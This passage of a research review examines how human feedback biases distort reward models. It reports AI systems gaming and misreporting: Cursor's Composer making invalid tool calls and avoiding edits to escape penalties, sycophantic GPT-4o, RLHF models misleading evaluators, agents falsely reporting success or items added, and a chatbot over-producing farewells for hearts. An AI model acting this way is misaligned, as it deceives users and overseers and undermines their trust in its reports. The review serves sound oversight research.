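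A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of the noise from that of the consequences. Two groups of people would compare the same clips, one with the sound on and one with it off, and researchers would fit a model to each group's choices. If the penalty for the cup were consistently larger in the first group's model, the difference would be due to the noise, because the events and their consequences are identical. Researchers should compare the product of weight and reward, since the two models might divide the same product differently between the two factors.

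### Summed reward or regret?

Even people who weigh every step equally may not be adding up rewards. Suppose a robot is five steps from a shelf and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the shelf, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose between them at random, but most people would surely prefer the first.

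Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that preferences follow *regret*, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available:

regret(clip) = Σ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)]

V\* is the expected total reward if the robot acts perfectly from now on. Q\* is the expected total reward if it first takes the action a_t and then acts perfectly. The best action, such as walking towards the shelf, has a regret of zero. Two steps in the wrong direction have a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to return.

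To test this, the researchers taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and driving cost small amounts. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

Each theory was scored on how well it predicted people's choices, using a loss that is lower for better predictions. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69, while summed reward scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. The last two losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the choices people actually made, so regret did better but left most of the variation unexplained. For a fixed difference in summed reward between two clips, people still tended to prefer the one that left the vehicle better placed.

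The choice of theory mattered most when data was scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, reward models based on regret led to near-perfect driving more often than those based on summed reward. With about 180 or more, both kinds always did. However, the researchers had chosen some of the clips to help the summed-reward model, which without them had led to worse driving than a random policy.

These participants knew the rewards and could see the whole map, so the experiment tested how they judged what they saw, not whether they noticed it. Nothing on the map happened by chance, so the experiment can't show whether people forgive a sound decision that ends badly, as the regret theory predicts, or judge it by its outcome, as Baron and Hershey's participants did. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on their training and how they are asked.

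Regret also doesn't fit event marks well. The best possible action has zero regret and every other action has more, so an annotator who marked events strictly by regret would give negative marks to mistakes and never give a positive one. But DeepMind's annotators gave positive marks for ordinary progress, such as picking up the orange duck. Those marks fit better with a comparison to the moment before, or to what the agent usually does.

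### Assuming the wrong theory

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that when people judge by regret but the reward model assumes they add up rewards, the model learns the negative of regret for each action and treats it as a reward. If it learns this perfectly, the best action in every situation earns zero, every other action earns less, and the agent learns the right behaviour faster than it would from the true reward.

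Small errors in a reward model can change how an agent behaves. Adding 0.1 to the reward for every step raises the totals for any two clips of equal length by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same and the comparisons can't reveal the error. But an agent that can prolong the episode now gets an extra 0.1 for each additional step. Subtracting 0.1 instead may make the agent rush to end the episode, even by failing.

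In 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grid worlds, the researchers compared treating the learned values as rewards with picking the highest-valued action at each step. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which method would do better from whether the best loop in the learned reward had a positive or negative total and whether the right behaviour was to finish. The positive loops resemble the positive circuits in Knox and Stone's experiments, but they arise here without any excess of praise.

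One remedy is to include clips that continue after the episode has ended, with a reward of zero for the extra steps. This gives the other rewards a fixed reference point. It helped, but Knox and colleagues (2023) still warn of an "arbitrary bias to seek or avoid termination". All the preferences in this study came from a program that followed the regret theory exactly.

DeepMind's loss includes a term for unmarked stretches, which would penalise a steady rise in utility of, say, 0.1 at every step. Removing that term to help with rarely noticed faults could therefore let utility drift upwards.

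### A peak bias with no people involved

A preference for peaks can also enter after the reward model has assigned rewards. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) report such a preference in the part of an agent that estimates how much reward to expect.

Their simulated agent chooses between two paths of ten steps. The steady path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The peaked path gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.95, the steady path is worth 16.05 and the peaked path 12.81. A small neural network trained by plain gradient descent nevertheless assigned the peaked path a higher value when a setting called λ was between about 0.15 and 0.50. The error disappeared with RMSprop, a training method that scales each adjustment according to the recent size of the gradients.

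The setting λ comes from *eligibility traces*, a method for passing credit back to earlier moments. After each step, the agent calculates how far the result differed from what it expected:

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

It then adjusts its estimate for the current situation in proportion to δ. With a trace, it also adjusts its estimates for earlier situations, scaling the adjustment by γλ for one step back, (γλ)² for two, and so on. If λ = 0, only the current estimate changes. If λ = 1, the adjustments shrink only through discounting, and all the reward that follows a situation affects its estimate.

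Veselý and colleagues say that large rewards cause "gradient shocks", which traces amplify and plain gradient descent can't absorb. But the loss they give for the experiment is not a standard trace method:

L = Σ λᵗ (V(s_t) − [r_t + γV(s_{t+1})])²

This formula weights errors by how late they occur in the episode and doesn't pass later errors back to earlier situations. At λ = 0, it trains only the first step. At λ = 1, it weights all steps equally and becomes ordinary one-step learning, although the paper's introduction associates λ = 1 with learning from the full return. For values in between, it nearly ignores the end of the episode. At λ = 0.3, the third step has a weight of 0.09 and the tenth about 0.00002.

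That suggests a simpler explanation for the result. Suppose the agent effectively learns about only the first few steps and counts the rest as zero:

| Steps that count | Steady path | Peaked path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 16.05 | 12.81 |

The peaked path wins only at an intermediate range, as in the experiment, because its big reward comes early. RMSprop could remove the error by letting the network learn from the small, late gradients too. This explanation is incomplete, since Veselý and colleagues report that the network overestimated the peaked path. Moving the peak to the eighth step, or repeating the experiment with standard traces, would help decide between the two.

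The paper presents its result as an account of the human peak-end rule, but it used no human judgements, and its rewards were already correct. It matters here mainly as a caution that if an agent trained on event marks favours dramatic moments, researchers should check its learning algorithm before they blame the annotators.

### Giving less weight to doubtful judgements

One way to correct a bias is to trust some judgements less than others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a factor β to the Bradley-Terry model:

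P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(A) − U(B)]))

A low β means that the choice says little about which option is better. Researchers usually set one value for all comparisons. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model how likely it is that each choice reflects a cognitive bias, and lower β as that probability D rises:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k[θ − D]))

With the settings for the larger dataset (k = 30 and θ = 0.4), a choice with a 30% probability of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with a 50% probability gets 0.05. Suppose three biased choices, each with a β of 0.05, oppose one sound choice with a β of 0.95. At the start of training, when the two answers have equal scores, the biased choices have a combined influence of 0.15, compared with 0.95 for the sound choice.

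The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases, with simulated annotators who gave three biased answers for every correct one. Before this training, the language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β of 1 reduced this to 1.8%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%. When the annotators gave five biased answers for every correct one, the model trained with the adjusted β was still correct 53.5% of the time.

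The method works only when the judge recognises the bias. The share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for four types that it identified less than 55% of the time. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each type to find where the judge was consistently wrong and reverse its scores.

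A similar judge could check two robot recordings for signs that a dramatic moment had decided the comparison, but it might not do this well. The eight biases in the smaller of the two datasets include anchoring and the sunk-cost fallacy but not the peak-end rule, and each question had a known right answer. When the question is how much a household minds a broken mug, a judge that overrules the annotator may be overruling a real preference. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism.

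A more basic limit with event marks is that the method works by reducing the influence of bad marks, so it does nothing about missing ones. A team could instead apply the idea to unmarked stretches, using a model to look for possible events and weakening the training signal for "no change" wherever it finds one. But a model that can detect the open cupboard could simply flag it to the annotator, who could then mark it.

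### Watching again

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) tried to reduce bias while collecting the judgements. Participants saw two short videos side by side, which looped until they made a choice, with no time limit. Bewley and Lecue hoped that this would "partially mitigate the peak-end effect". They had no group that watched each video only once, so the experiment can't show whether the looping helped.

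Looping is one of the few measures that could help with both kinds of error. A second viewing may correct a judgement that relied too heavily on the ending, and gives people another chance to see what they missed. Looping is practical for short clips, but it doubles the work for a five-minute episode, and people who don't suspect a fault have little reason to look for one.

The study also shows how a reward model can credit the wrong moments even when people judge well. It collected preferences from 62 people and spread the estimated score for each recording evenly over its steps. In one task, an agent had to cross a maze to reach food. Most recorded agents that got to the top third of the maze went on to the food, so the model rewarded the whole top third. The new agent trained on this reward solved most of the maze but stopped short of the food.

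In another task, a car always started facing right, and most successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead to a goal on the right. The reward model learned to penalise leaving the narrow corridor along this route. Some of the trained cars then drove straight ahead when the goal was behind them.

Event marks should help here, because an annotator who clicks when the agent reaches the food identifies the moment that mattered. Feedback at later stages of training helped in a separate test. One person's comparisons taught a simulated spacecraft to get close to the ground at any speed, and it crashed. When the researchers spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the model learned to penalise a fast descent, because the person could respond to the crashes, which are hard to miss.

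### Asking about more of the episode

Denser labels, such as Mao and colleagues' label for every interval, leave fewer moments that annotators can skip. This helps them catch setbacks in the task itself, but not the open cupboard door, because an annotator can correctly label an interval as progress while the robot walks away from the door.

Links between events, like those in Nie and colleagues' labels, address a different problem, which is that discounting removes credit from earlier actions. A label could restore that credit by tying a scald to the moment three minutes earlier when the robot ran the bath without testing the water, but someone would still have to notice the scald and know its cause.

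Designers can also train the annotators. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training procedures and interfaces that lead people to judge by whichever theory the reward model is based on, such as regret. This could make people's judgements match the model, but they can't apply any theory to an event they haven't seen.

The corrections divide up as follows:

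| Correction | Misjudged events | Missed events | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state (Early and colleagues) | Can represent a bias but not identify it | No | Scores from a program |
| Learned weights (Kim and colleagues) | Can represent a bias but not identify it | No | The researchers' own comparisons |
| Lower β for doubtful choices (Horter and colleagues) | Yes, if the judge recognises the bias | No | Simulated biased answers |
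| Looping clips (Bewley and Lecue) | Possibly | Possibly | 62 people, no comparison group |
| A label for every interval (Mao and colleagues) | No | Only setbacks in the task | Human labels and a real robot |

### Following a missed mark into the reward model

None of these experiments varied how noticeable an event was and then measured the effect on a trained reward model. Such an experiment needs a simulator that records everything that happens, so that researchers know which events nobody marked.

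The experiments would start with faults that do the household equal harm but differ in how easily people notice them. The cleanest design uses one fault and changes only its presentation. For example, a robot knocks a mug off a table, and the mug either shatters loudly in the centre of the picture or breaks silently at the edge. Independently varying the mug's value, by using either a cheap mug or an heirloom the robot has been instructed to protect, would show how far annotators' marks follow salience and how far they follow importance. Each annotator should see only one version of a recording. If each recording had a different annotator, about 200 recordings of each version would usually be enough to distinguish a noticing rate of 10% from one of 20%.

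The researchers would then train reward models on three sets of marks from the same episodes:

- the marks that annotators actually made;
- a complete set generated from the simulator's record;
- the complete set with marks deleted at random until it is as small as the first.

The third set is essential because a model trained on the annotators' marks might do worse than one trained on complete marks simply because it had less data. A difference between the models trained on the first and third sets would suggest that the annotators' choice of events mattered, although the researchers would also have to check for marks with the wrong sign or bad timing.

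To test each model, they would score pairs of new episodes that are identical except for one fault, and compare how much the loud break and the quiet one each lower the utility. The test would have to use the same camera view and sound as training, or the model might fail because the input was unfamiliar. With DeepMind's loss and C = 1, the earlier calculation predicts about a 40-fold difference between faults noticed 90% and 10% of the time. A real network might do better by learning from the loud breaks that broken mugs are bad and applying this to the quiet ones. It might also do worse, if it learned that breaking things at the edge of the picture is harmless.

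Finally, the researchers would train agents on each reward model and count the faults in the simulator's record. Unlike the Playhouse agents, these agents should not keep imitating people during this stage. If agents trained on the annotators' marks broke fewer mugs in full view and more at the edge, while agents trained on the randomly thinned marks did not, the experiment would have traced the agents' learned fault to what people overlooked.

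## Field evidence from language models and software agents

Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants collect something close to event marks from millions of people. Users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, but they usually click nothing. Unlike DeepMind's annotators, they get no instructions or pay, and they wanted the reply for their own purposes. Overlooking a fault is therefore only one of many possible reasons for a missing click.

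### Ratings that users volunteer

In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 Google developers used a coding assistant over nine weeks and rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from the Meta AI chatbot receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that the user adds by holding a finger on the message.

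These rates don't show how many faults users passed over, because measuring that requires grading the unrated replies too. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) did this in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in 2022. Three crowdworkers judged each reply in samples of liked, disliked and unrated replies. Scaling their verdicts to all 2.8 million replies gives a noticing rate of about 6% for bad replies and 2% for good ones. Users may have noticed many more bad replies than they clicked on, though, since only 31% of users ever gave feedback.

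The clicks were also unreliable. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports an early check of a smaller version of the dataset, in which crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. In the larger dataset, they considered about half of the disliked replies good.

In ordinary conversations, users flagged inappropriate replies about 17% as often as crowdworkers found them, and nonsensical replies about 22% as often. If striking faults drew more clicks, the rate for inappropriate replies should have been much higher than the rate for nonsensical ones. In conversations where a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages, inappropriate replies were four times as common, but users flagged them no more often than in ordinary conversations. Users who provoke a chatbot into rudeness probably don't object to the rude replies. These comparisons of totals are rough, but they suggest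 that users' aims influenced the clicks at least as much as salience did.

The balance of praise and blame also depends on how people can respond. BlenderBot's users gave similar numbers of likes and dislikes. When Nam and colleagues used a language model to look for satisfaction or frustration in developers' next messages, they found one or the other in about 8% of turns, and seven in eight of these were negative. Developers have to complain to get a bad answer fixed but gain nothing by praising a good one. This method finds many more reactions than the buttons do, but it misses any error the developer hasn't spotted.

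### Hearts at the end of a conversation

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which messages users would mark with a heart. They labelled each message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't, so the absence of a heart counted as a negative example. They then used the reward model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a chatbot.

Users often left a heart as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. In the version that put the most weight on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said goodbye repeatedly when one user typed gibberish.

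The training succeeded on its target measure, as hearts rose by 28% in a live test with at least a million prompts per version. But hearts were so rare that this was only 280 more per million replies, compared with about 21,000 more replies containing "bye".

The clearest field example of a reward model crediting the wrong moment involves heart reactions to farewells. A user who puts a heart on a farewell may well be giving thanks for the whole conversation, but the reward model learned to score the farewell itself highly. The data don't show that users marked the farewell because it was salient. The end of a conversation is a natural time to say thank you, so people would probably put a heart there even if the last message were dull.

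### Harm that users don't recognise

Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude show how users respond to less obvious harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions by whether Claude might be distorting a user's beliefs, making moral judgements for them or scripting their personal decisions. Users gave the flagged conversations a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

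Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words in ways that didn't reflect their own values, for example by sending an ex-partner a message it had drafted. These users often said they regretted it.

The pattern fits the idea that people mark only the harm they recognise. Flattery explains the high ratings just as well, since Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought. The low ratings also partly reflect the method, because the classifier relied on signs such as regret to detect harmful actions. The data therefore can't separate salience from flattery.

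A bias in users' clicks may be weaker in a company's reward model. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts and used the model to choose among them. Its choices neither favoured nor discouraged the worrying replies by much.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

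A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

The account establishes that OpenAI began rewarding the model for thumbs-up clicks in the same update that made it sycophantic, but not that the clicks were responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment", says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, and gives no results for a version trained without the new signal, which would show how much the clicks contributed to the sycophancy.

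The account is better evidence about testing. Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users seemed to like it, but counting thumbs-up clicks can't reveal a fault that leads users to give more of them. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

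OpenAI's explanation is that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, which is a bias in judging a reply they have read. Nothing in the account suggests that salience was the main cause, but it could have contributed, because praise is visible immediately and the harm from an impulsive decision appears later. Self-selection is also possible, if the people who click enjoy praise more than those who don't click.

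### Accepted and rejected edits

Coding assistants get feedback on much more of their work, because developers usually have to keep or discard each change. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its own model, Composer, on how users respond. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor converts user interactions into rewards, then updates, tests and releases the model, as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

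An accepted edit shows only that the developer had no reason to reject it at the time. Suppose Composer writes a function that rounds every line of an invoice before adding them up. The code runs, the developer keeps it, and three weeks later the accounts don't balance. Cursor could have released 100 newer versions by then. Jackson and colleagues say that most feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit, and they want nearly all of their training data to come from the current version. A complaint after three weeks would be too late, and the edit would already have earned as much reward as one that rounded correctly.

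Checking whether an edit stays in the code is better than counting acceptances, because it catches edits that developers accept and later delete. But an edit also stays if nobody looks at it again.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get things done. They say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better. The argument is persuasive for code that crashes, since users notice at once. It doesn't apply to defects that users discover later, because the reward then doesn't capture what they want.

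Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the feedback. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid attempt to use a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer therefore learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid attempts on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid attempts as failures, and the second by changing the reward.

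Cursor's own rules caused both gaps, so neither is a case of users overlooking something. The gaps still show that agents can learn to move their failures to places where nobody marks them, as the calculation about faults at the edge of the picture predicted. For hidden defects, the records don't show why the developer accepted the code. The rounding error may have been inconspicuous, or the developer may have been in a hurry or not known the accounting rule.

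### Errors that paid reviewers miss

Self-selection matters less when researchers choose what people review. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI chose which of a language model's solutions to mathematics problems people would label step by step. The training data included labels only up to the first mistake in each solution. Later steps have no labels because of this rule, so the missing labels show nothing about salience. The rule makes sense in mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate the rest. In the cup episode, it would discard feedback on everything after the drop, including the recovery.

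*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) compared language models with contractors paid to review code. The models caught more bugs, and they also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless. Those people had been asked to judge the work, so reluctance to give feedback can't explain why they missed the errors. Lack of time or expertise could explain it, and the comparison did not separate either from the effects of salience.

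In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied models trained on such judgements. They gave people three to ten minutes to check answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training on human feedback did not make the models better at the tasks, but people's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. The trained models' programs also contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for. This is consistent with training removing conspicuous faults and leaving the others. But the models had also become more persuasive and the evaluators had little time, and both may have contributed to the mistaken approvals.

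### People checking an agent's work

Agents that carry out long tasks produce much more material to check. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises two small studies of how developers handle this. In one, four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details in the assistant's output. In the other, seventeen developers said they spot-checked the work instead of reviewing all of it.

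In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured what people miss when they oversee an agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong.

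In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. Two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. The agent had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. On another task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart when it had added two, and the participant believed the log.

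In the second study, participants judged completed runs using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between summaries. People who approved a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. They had inferred from the agent's plan that the result was right, which is more an error of judgement than a failure to notice something.

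The third study comes closest to testing salience. Each participant judged four runs with the ordinary record of the agent's actions, and four with a new display that highlighted relevant text and parts of screenshots. The agent's answer was wrong in half of the runs. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display. The published averages imply that participants approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. Among participants who missed an error, average confidence was 3.6 on a seven-point scale with the ordinary record and 4.8 with the new display.

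Highlighting didn't help people catch more errors, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. The highlights were based on the agent's own claims, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. This made the agent's justification more conspicuous and may have made its mistake harder to notice. Participants also had a soft limit of five minutes per task, so time pressure could also explain the result.

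### Blaming a step in a long run

Who&When is a public collection of failed runs by teams of language-model agents, with human labels for the agent responsible and the "decisive" mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace 88 of these failures to their earliest fault.

The model chose the step that humans had labelled in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. The earlier steps came a median of three steps before the labelled one. In these runs, a plan or list of facts had usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the labelled step relied on it. The model's choice was within one step of the human label in 66% of the shorter runs but only 45% of the longer ones.

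This difference is consistent with a tendency to blame the moment when a mistake becomes visible, but it doesn't identify salience as the cause. The people had a different task, which was to choose the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. That step can reasonably come after the first fault. Wang and colleagues also have no measure of how well the model's choices agree with those of human annotators using the same instructions.

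A simple text search revealed a clearer problem. In 26 of the 58 runs from one system, a content filter crashed the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs. Some of those agents may also have made mistakes, but annotators had to name an agent, so they could not have blamed the software no matter how much attention they paid.

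### Language models as judges of agents

Teams increasingly use a language model to judge agent runs because there are too many for people to read. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, studied a judge that passes failed runs. In one example, an airline booking returned an error because the payment didn't add up. The judge passed the run even though the agent had told the customer that the booking succeeded.

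Quinn and colleagues had a language model revise the judge's written instructions, using runs whose true outcomes were known. They then tested the original and revised instructions on 62 other customer-service runs, of which 52 had failed. The judge passed nine of the failures with the original instructions and six with the revised ones. That is one third fewer, a difference of three runs, although the paper describes it as about half as many. On a shopping task, the judge passed 23 of 47 failures with the original instructions and 22 with the revised ones.

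The judge was also a small model, with seven billion parameters, and it barely distinguished success from failure. With the original instructions, it passed 20% of the successful customer-service runs and 17% of the failed ones. Quinn and colleagues attribute the false passes to fluent reports. In the three false passes that the new instructions corrected, the judge had accepted a confident statement from the agent over evidence elsewhere in the record. However, a judge this weak could make such errors for many reasons. Researchers could test whether the closing message caused them by replacing a polished message with a plain one and leaving the rest of each run unchanged.

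### Telling the causes apart

None of these cases identifies salience as the cause, mainly because none isolated it as the proposed experiment with the broken mug would. The competing explanations also predict different results in fairly simple experiments:

| Explanation | What to change or ask |
|---|---|
| Self-selection | Ask a random sample of users for ratings, and compare them with volunteered ones |
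| Flattery | Keep the fault and change only the tone of the reply |
| Lack of expertise | Point out the fault afterwards and ask whether it is a mistake |
| Limited time | Give some reviewers twice as long |
| Salience | Keep the fault and its consequences, and change only where it appears |

For the aquarium task, researchers could put the estimated youth price either in the first line of the agent's answer or in the middle of its log, then ask the people who missed it whether it mattered.

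The effects of time and salience would still be hard to separate, since a reviewer with unlimited time could read the whole log. Researchers should test both positions under several time limits. If the gap between them closed when people had ten minutes instead of five, a team could fix the problem by paying for longer reviews. Otherwise, it would need to change what reviewers see.
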